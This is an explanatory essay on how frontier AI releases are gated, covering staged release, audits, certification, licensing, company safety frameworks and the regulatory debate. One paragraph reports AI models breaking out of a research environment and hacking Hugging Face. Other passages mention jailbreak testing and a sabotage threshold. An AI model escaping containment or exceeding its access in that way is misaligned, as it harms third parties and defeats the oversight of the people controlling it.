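# Internal Staged Release and External Certification or Licensing of AI Products

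## How AI products are released and who can stop a release

Releasing an AI product means making it available to people outside the company that built it. The product may be a chatbot, an interface through which other firms send requests to a model, or a file of the model's parameters that anyone can download. Most disputes about release concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts models as frontier if they are within a year of the state of the art, and notes that the newest systems are the least understood, simply because they are new.

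A developer may decide for itself when to release an AI product, or it may first need approval from a government agency or an independent certifier. In both cases the product must pass a release gate, a decision point that comes before more people get access to it. One product can face several gates, since an update or a new group of users requires a new decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the deployment of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, as a stage that needs criteria for release, update and retraction.

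### Two errors

Premature deployment is making an AI product available before the evidence supports the judgement that its remaining risks are acceptable. Whether a deployment is premature depends on the evidence at the time of release, not on what happens afterwards, so a company that releases a barely tested model has deployed it prematurely even if no trouble follows. Remaining risks are those left after the developer has added safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer adds more safeguards, halts the release or recalls the product. The opposite error to premature deployment is to keep holding a product back once the evidence is good enough.

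Releasing too early exposes users and bystanders to harm, and the size of that harm depends partly on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for everybody at once or switch it off. It can't do either with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because copies stay in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that people can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models far more easily.

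Holding a product back too long keeps people from using it. It also keeps outside researchers from studying the model and perhaps finding flaws that its developer missed. Delay adds little safety where other companies already offer something equivalent. The relevant measure in that case is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, although according to the same report, many small additions can add up to a large one.

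Reasonable reviewers can agree on every test result and still disagree about release if they weigh the possible harm and the loss from delay differently. Let *p* be the probability that a product is unacceptably dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *D* the loss from holding it back if it is not. Holding back has the lower expected loss when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*H* + *D*). If the harm would be fifty times the loss from delay, the developer should hold the product back at any probability above about 2%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%.

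Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. Better evidence reduces both by pushing *p* towards 0 or 1, but gathering it causes delay. Governments face the same problem when they write rules for a new technology. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks useless regulation and waiting risks serious harm.

### Staged release, in 2019 and now

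Staged release is meant to give developers an option between full release and no release. They widen access in steps and use each step to find problems before the next.

The term "staged release" entered AI with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a much smaller version instead of the full model, because people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and abuse. By May it was calling this plan staged release, and said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and look at the effects of each stage. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

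OpenAI used the intervals between releases for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes agreements that gave four outside research groups early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought the detector too unreliable to use alone.

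OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but that finding is hard to interpret. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums, where they saw people with little technical skill discussing misuse, and they acknowledged that state-sponsored groups are much harder to observe. It is also impossible to tell from the record whether the staged release prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent.

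Meanwhile the delay was losing its point. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. (Some researchers had called the original decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported.)

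It is less clear what would have stopped the process. The company's May update lists the factors it weighed, including how easily people could use each model size, how soon others would replicate it and how much demand there was for good uses, but sets no threshold for any of them. In August OpenAI did say that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. The release could therefore have been stopped, but only OpenAI could tell when it should be.

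GPT-2 was an open-weight model, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was published and could stage the release only by capability, publishing weaker versions first. Most frontier developers now keep their models on their own servers and stage releases by audience instead. Staff use the model first, followed by trusted partners, and then customers or the general public. Use within the company that built the model is called internal deployment, whether or not a public release follows. A developer can also hold back functions at first, for instance by letting early users talk to the model but not retrain it on their own data.

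Between release steps, a developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, enforce rules and cut off whoever breaks them. These controls are the developer's own choices about its interface, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes of the main proposals for gradual and restricted access. They also depend on keeping the model's parameters secret. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the parameters later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked them 12 days after the launch. It also notes that release steps have no standard length, while serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

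A staged release can involve outsiders without giving them a veto. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because testers who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

### Evaluation, audit, certificate, licence

People use these four words loosely, and the differences determine whether anyone outside the company can stop a release.

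An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how often it writes working attack code. The developer can run the evaluation itself or give access to an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews the developer's own risk assessment. Governments also evaluate models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the developer decides what to do about an evaluation's findings.

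An audit compares what the auditor finds with requirements set beforehand, according to *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for this kind of checking. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover the whole company, including its security against theft and its internal deployment, because a model can do harm even if no outside customer has ever used it.

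Under the same vocabulary, a third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. A consultant who acts for the developer and under its control is doing first-party work, even if employed by another firm.

Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a product or company meets a stated standard. If a company makes that statement about itself, it is only a declaration. Certification may be voluntary or compulsory, and ISO/IEC cautions that it carries no legal guarantee of its own. Much of its value is as a signal, because the public can observe it and infer a quality they cannot check, such as safety.

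A licence is government permission that a developer must have to release a product lawfully. The US definition, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers an agency's "permit, certificate, approval, registration" and other forms of permission, so a certificate that a federal agency requires can be a licence. Applicants generally have to prove that they are eligible, according to USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies*. Where no licence is required, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop the release.

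| | Who decides | On what evidence | Power to stop a release | Power after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The evaluator reports; the developer decides | Tests, with the access the developer allows | None | None, beyond further testing and publishing |
| Audit | The auditor judges; the developer decides | Tests, internal records and staff interviews, set against a standard | None | Can review again and revise its conclusion |
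| Certificate | The certifier | Proof that the product or company meets the standard | Only where a law or contract requires the certificate | Can check again, and suspend or withdraw the certificate |
| Licence | A government agency | What the applicant submits and what the law lets the agency demand | Yes | Can add conditions, suspend or revoke |

### One model at three gates

Suppose a company has trained a model called Ferret. In the company's tests, Ferret finds serious flaws in widely used programs that human reviewers had missed for years, and it writes working attack code for some of those flaws. People who maintain software could use Ferret to repair their programs, but criminals could use it to break into them. The company has trained Ferret to refuse requests that look like attacks, and it wants to sell access to anyone who will pay.

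The company first checks what its safety framework requires. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards before release. These rules vary between companies. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, a "High" rating meant release with safeguards at OpenAI and no release at Meta, though the two companies define the rating differently. The staff then test Ferret with its refusals switched off, to learn what it can do, and with them switched on, to learn how easily a determined user can get around them.

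These people will always see more of Ferret than any outsider, and they have more options than anyone else. They can retrain the model. They can give it to the maintainers of important software two months before the public, so that the maintainers can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If customers misuse it, they can close the accounts the same day. Unless a law forbids it, they can also overrule their own test results and release the model.

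A certifier would first check whether a standard covers models that find software flaws. Without one, it could not certify Ferret. If a standard exists, the certifier would next consider how much access evaluators have to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels. With "black-box" access, the lowest level, evaluators send the model requests and read its replies, with little background information. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view inside the model and substantial information. The paper suggests this level for models with a significant jump in capability, which would include Ferret. "White-box" access gives evaluators full access to the model. The certifier would also want to know who inside the company can use the version without refusals, and how well the company protects the parameters from theft.

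If the certifier refuses, the company can still release Ferret without a certificate unless the law requires one. Large customers and insurers might then stay away, which may or may not change the company's mind. If the certifier agrees, the certificate covers Ferret as it was on the day of the tests. Suppose that three weeks later the company connects Ferret to a tool for running code on remote machines. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should state explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, in which case the company would need a new review. In the meantime, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but it cannot take Ferret off the market.

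The licensing agency would ask whether the company has proved that Ferret meets the legal test. It could demand documents as far as its statute allows. It might also have classified information about hackers and their targets that neither the company nor a certifier can get, such as evidence that a foreign intelligence service is already exploiting one of the flaws Ferret found.

The agency could refuse a licence, which would make release illegal. It could also grant a licence with conditions, for instance that only vetted security firms may use Ferret for the first six months and that the company must report every serious incident. Later it could tighten those conditions or revoke the licence. But if the licence had allowed the company to publish Ferret's parameters, revoking it would stop the company from distributing more copies but would not remove the copies already on other people's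 computers. And if the agency took a year to decide, the maintainers would spend that year without a tool that could have found flaws in their software, which is an example of the second error.

### Who should hold the gate

There are three competing positions on who should decide whether an AI product is released. The first is that the developer should decide, because it knows the model best and can act fastest when something goes wrong. The second is that no frontier model should reach the public until a government agency has approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider this option seriously. The third is that independent certifiers should decide, because they can judge a model without the developer's commercial interest and without relying on the state for all the expertise.

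## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of Anthropic's framework by the research institute GovAI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. But each company still writes its own thresholds, and its own staff judge whether a model has reached them.

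### How an internal gate works

An internal gate starts from a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has five main thresholds. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. The other two concern AI research, where a model might greatly speed up progress or do the whole job of any Google team that works on improving AI. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each one to give itself time to prepare. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

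OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model called Astra in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

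The four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are different again. One covers models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the few experts able to design new ones. A third covers AI systems that an organisation relies on so heavily that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers automated research. None covers cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

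Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if it saw or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If developers normally triple both their computing power and their algorithmic efficiency in a year, their effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, and their effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

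Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based the finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

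Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop a release, but it calls for heavier precautions, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version, the company must also bring in an outside reviewer.

Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, Google's staff test how close it is to each threshold. They repeat the full assessment for a later version only if it has meaningful new abilities that might undermine the earlier reasons for thinking the model safe. Staff try to give the model the tools and computing power that people will probably use with it, since testing the model alone could miss some of what it can do. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few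 trusted testers.

The next step depends on the kind of danger. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises automated filters for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Google leaves more to be decided when a model reaches the threshold. Its staff must then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may consider marginal risk, which is lower if a rival's equally capable model has weaker protection.

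Competition affects Anthropic's rules too. Its first policy promised a pause if safeguards fell behind, according to GovAI. The current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic does commit to delay if it has a model over the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

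At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. However, both bodies must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. According to The Decoder, they rely on one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Google gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

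Employees can object to a release but cannot veto it. Anthropic lets at least 200 of them read its risk reports in full. Staff who think the company is breaking its policy can report this anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets a summary of these anonymous reports every quarter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. The review cannot block a release, though it can embarrass the chief executive.

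The public sees an edited version of all this. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and must disclose where it has made cuts. It releases models between reports, but publishes a separate analysis if a model is significantly more capable than those already covered. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on sabotage as a series of claims with evidence for each, and includes Claude's review of the argument. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the company's own tests, outside testing and attempts to break the safeguards.

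### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to offer it to the public. Urwin (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* that the model had exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, many of them unnoticed for decades. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted partners for initial testing, so that software teams would have time to repair the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

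This is staged release by audience, which can make sense given the trade-off between the two errors. If the possible harm *H* is fifty times the loss from delay *D*, the threshold for holding back is about 2%. If vetting the users cuts *H* to twice *D*, the threshold rises to 33%. A developer that sees a 10% chance of unacceptable danger should then give the model to its partners and keep it from everyone else. The calculation assumes that the partners keep their access secure and that much of the benefit comes from their work. Both assumptions are more plausible for firms that repair widely used software than for a random sample of customers.

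None of Anthropic's four capability thresholds required this decision, since none of them concerns cyberattacks. Supporters of internal gates can take this as a point in their favour, because the company acted on a danger that its written rules did not cover. A regulator bound by a fixed list of dangers might have had no legal ground to act. But it also means that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing a threshold in its own policy. (The announcement brought the company a great deal of attention as well, so caution may not have been its only motive.)

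Other developers did much the same. Urwin reports that OpenAI gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to selected partners first. At the end of September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's October report on Argon describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

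Anthropic moved from a single restricted model to separate versions for separate audiences. By June, people abroad were using a newer model, Fable 5, until the US government temporarily restricted foreign access. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

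The idea behind the two versions predates both. In plans from October 2024 that are still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described loosening safeguards for some users after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. A biologist who studies dangerous viruses, for example, needs answers that a filter for the general public would block. With two tiers, the developer can strengthen that filter without shutting the biologist out. The arrangement could still fail if a member of the public found a way around Fable's safeguards, or if an approved organisation misused Mythos or lost control of its account.

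### Why the developer might be the best judge

The people who trained a new model and watched earlier versions fail know it better than anyone outside the company. Anthropic has some recent evidence that insiders can also outperform a large group of outside testers. It built an automated system to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and compared the results with those of the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the system met the company's goal of matching or beating hundreds of bounty hunters combined.

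Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself, and the comparison covers only one kind of safeguard. Knowing a model well does not guarantee good tests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating that ability was low.

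A bigger problem for the argument is that developers can share what they know. Anthropic's own policy provides for outside reviewers to read risk reports with almost nothing removed. If reviewers can learn enough that way, the developer's better knowledge is a reason to require it to share that knowledge. The case for leaving the decision with the developer then holds only if important knowledge can't be passed on, perhaps because it consists of hunches from months of working with the model, or because sharing it would help rivals.

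Limited use can also reveal what tests miss, because testers only try what they think of. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) credited "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models and learning from each release, with improving its safety systems. This is an argument for releasing early as well as gradually. A weak model's failures usually do little harm, and the developer can learn from them what to fix before a stronger model makes the same mistakes. Users and institutions also get time to adapt. If a company kept its models private for two years, the public would face two years of changes at once, and the company would have learned about the models only from its own staff.

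How much a company can learn this way depends on how often things go wrong. If 1% of conversations have some fault, a few thousand conversations will reveal it. Rare disasters are harder to detect. If partners use a model a million times without a disaster, that rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about three in a million (the upper limit after *n* uneventful uses is roughly 3/*n*). If the public then uses the model a billion times, there could still be 3,000 disasters. This also assumes that the public behaves like the partners, whom the company chose because they were unlikely to do harm.

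Learning from use is only reasonable if the developer can stop when it finds something bad. The developer of a hosted model can do this without asking a court or an agency first, which is probably the strongest part of the case. However, it cannot take back what the model has already produced, such as working attack code that a customer got before their account was closed. The argument also fails if somebody steals the model, which is why Google recommends extra protection against insiders and well-resourced hackers for models that reach its misuse thresholds.

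Defenders of internal gates add that companies lose customers and face lawsuits when they make mistakes. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections, while it faced legal scrutiny over the chatbot's conversations with young people. The timing fits the argument, although it doesn't prove legal pressure was the cause. The example also shows a weakness of relying on such pressure, which builds only after people believe a product has done harm.

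This reasoning is weakest for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. If *V* is everything the company could lose, its expected penalty is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *V*. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. At that value, it would lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger. A developer also may not bear all the reputational harm it causes, because a scandal at one company may make the public trust all developers less, including careful ones.

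Finally, a company can change its rules in weeks, while a legislature may take years. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes fixed problems that might have lasted much longer under a regulator. For example, readers of version 3.0 noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning within six weeks.

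OpenAI also acted quickly after an incident in July, when its models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced closer monitoring and stricter isolation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company was also rewriting its framework, and the new monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs. The incident reflects poorly on OpenAI's earlier precautions, but a licensing agency would be very unlikely to change its requirements so soon.

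Being able to change a policy quickly is useful only if the company uses that speed to improve the rules. Executives who can tighten a policy in a month can loosen it just as quickly, and a rule they can drop when it becomes expensive to follow does little to control releases. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which slows the process a little, but no outsider has to agree.

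### Sacks, Amodei and the "DMV for AI"

Someone who doubts all this could still prefer an internal gate because they think a government one would be worse. David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has made this argument most prominently. His dispute with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became a public exchange in August 2026.

It began on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Kahn reports that another investor, Gavin Baker, accused Amodei of wanting a future in which only Anthropic and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. Baker also claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that he had ever said so. Sacks repeated an older charge, that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture. On this view, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules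 that it can easily afford to follow but that drive out start-ups and open models.

Amodei replied on the social network X that the effect of regulation depends on what it consists of, though some people in Silicon Valley assume that all regulation leads to capture and many people elsewhere assume that it restrains corporate power. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported, he wrote, exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he attributed this to the cost of computing. He also said that he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models.

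The exemptions in Amodei's reply are a good answer to the charge that small firms could not afford to comply. They make capture through compliance costs less likely, but they do less to prevent a subtler form, in which the largest companies supply most of an agency's experts and ideas, and the agency gradually comes to treat their way of working as the standard. An exemption based on size also stops protecting a start-up once it grows into a serious rival.

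Sacks made his other objections only after this post. He warned that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. In Sacks's summary, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

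The objection about queues depends heavily on how many models need approval and how many reviewers there are. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from application to decision is the average length of a review divided by the share of the agency's capacity that is free. If reviews average a month, a developer waits an average of two months for a decision when the agency is half busy and ten months when it is 90% busy. An agency that reviewed only frontier models and had staff to spare might avoid the delays Sacks predicts, but one that had to approve every update on a small budget would probably cause them.

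Kahn responds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That is true, but a labelling rule is a weak comparison with a licence because it does not delay a release by months. His comparison with other industries is better. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and regulation is not the main reason a few firms dominate the car industry. Still, delaying a restaurant's opening does not give a foreign rival the strategic advantage that Sacks worries about.

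Anthropic has one of the most detailed internal gates but does not regard it as sufficient for the industry, and it would be wrong to read Amodei as a defender of internal gates in this dispute. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), written in November, Amodei treats as an important question whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and he proposes principles for legislation.

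### Published rules with outside audits

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a middle course in June 2026, in which developers would publish their safety frameworks and submit to independent audits. The developer would still decide on release, which would preserve the advantages of knowledge and speed. The proposal would also avoid Sacks's queue if the developer may release its model before the audit is finished. With the audits, the public would no longer have to take the developer's word that it followed its own rules.

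Anthropic already does part of this voluntarily. About once a year, it commissions an outside firm to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. For a full review of a risk report, it seeks reviewers with no financial interest in the company and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers may publish disagreements if they do not reveal confidential information. Anthropic calls this an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such work.

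Deciding what standard to audit a company against is difficult. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework can find a missing signature or a skipped test. But Anthropic could pass that audit without anyone asking whether its models write attack code, because its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A company with very lax rules could pass even more easily. To catch such gaps, the auditor has to be free to criticise the framework itself, which requires a standard the developer did not write.

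## The case for a government licence

If auditors need a standard that the developer did not write, a government could write one and make it compulsory. In September 2026 at least 18 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the US Senate for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026). A licence would go further, because a developer could not release a frontier model until an agency agreed that it met the standard.

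### How approval regulation works

A licence of this kind is a form of approval regulation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already applies it to medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to aircraft.

The licensing process starts when a company plans a step that the law regulates. A company that wants to sell a new drug across state lines needs FDA approval. An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate for a new design, then separate approvals for the factory and for each aircraft it builds. Drug companies come under review long before they have anything to sell. They must notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

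The applicant then has to produce the evidence and pay for it. A drug company has to show through well-controlled studies that its drug works, and do enough testing to show that it is safe for the use on the label. An aircraft manufacturer has to show, through calculations, ground tests and flights, that its design meets detailed engineering rules. If the design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

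Requiring a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. A developer whose AI model has unclear test results can't release it under a licensing law, but could if the government had to prove a model dangerous before stopping it. Evidence about frontier models is usually thin, so this difference is a large part of the case for a licence.

The regulator can approve the product, refuse it or ask for more evidence. The FDA aims to decide most standard applications within ten months of accepting them. It can attach conditions, such as requiring that only specially trained doctors prescribe the drug or that the company run further studies. The FDA can later withdraw approval after offering the company a hearing, and the health secretary can suspend approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard. The FAA can order repairs to every aircraft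 of a given type, or ground them all.

A licensing law also has to settle what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Today a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but between 1938 and 1962 a company could start selling if the agency did not object in time. Some AI proposals resemble the older rule. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews one in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block any, and developers may go ahead if CAISI does not finish in time. The institute points out that such a rule binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up. The deadline would prevent the queues that Sacks fears, but an overworked agency would let models through unexamined.

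### Where drugs and aircraft are poor models

A drug has a fixed formula, but an AI model's behaviour depends on later training, what users type and which other systems it connects to, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes. Drug trials predict effects on later patients partly because the pill stays the same and patients rarely try to make it more harmful, whereas some users will try to make an AI model more harmful.

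Drug regulators also weigh risks and benefits that mostly fall on the same person. If Ferret, the hypothetical model from the first section, helped criminals break into a hospital's computers, the patients who suffered might never have used it. An AI licensing agency would have to weigh one group's benefits against another group's safety, and it could not run a trial to measure how often such a disaster would happen.

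Aircraft approval is a better match in this respect, because the FAA protects people on the ground and concentrates on rare disasters. Manufacturers of large airliners have to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which engineers conventionally take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. They calculate this from the failure rates of parts and the number of independent backups. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, so a developer would need about three billion uses without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate the same rate by observation alone.

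Aircraft approval also distinguishes minor design changes from major ones that need a full review. An AI agency would need the same distinction, or every update would have to wait for a full review. But a small amount of extra training can sometimes greatly change a model's behaviour, so it would be harder to tell in advance which changes are minor.

According to Just Security, models' abilities are easiest to measure in cybersecurity, because a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on this in directing the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, though it also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". Such tests would work well for triggering a review but would be less useful for deciding the outcome, since an ability like Ferret's can help both defenders and attackers. The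 agency would still have to judge the safeguards and decide who should get access.

### Five developers and one reviewer

A licence might help even if the agency judged models no better than developers do. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) made the underlying argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. If anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is too optimistic. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

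Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single reviewer with the same error rate would approve it 10% of the time. For the group to match that, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

The comparison reverses if the model is good. If a reviewer wrongly blocks good models 10% of the time, five developers with the same error rate would all withhold the model only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵).

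| Independent developers | Chance that at least one releases a dangerous model | Chance that all withhold a good model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | Practically zero |

A single reviewer therefore cuts the chance of a dangerous release by 31 percentage points and raises the chance of losing a good model by 10. With *p*, *H* and *D* as in the first section, the reviewer is the better choice when 0.31*pH* > 0.10(1 − *p*)*D*. If the harm is fifty times the loss from delay, the probability that the model is dangerous must exceed about 0.6%, and if the harm equals the loss, it must exceed 24%. The real thresholds are higher, because these figures leave out the time that good models spend waiting for a review they eventually pass.

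The most doubtful assumption is that developers' errors are independent. Frontier developers run similar tests and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so they will tend to miss the same things. If all five made the same judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41% to 25%. The argument also assumes that one release does all the damage. That is roughly true of an open-weight model, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model.

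Developers could try to solve the problem among themselves. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone defer to the group in some way. A developer that sees four rivals holding back should ask whether they have noticed something it missed, but it might instead see a chance to get ahead of them. Voluntary arrangements are weakest against the least cautious developer, which is the main source of the risk. Just Security points out that a voluntary system can't bind a developer that doesn't want to be bound.

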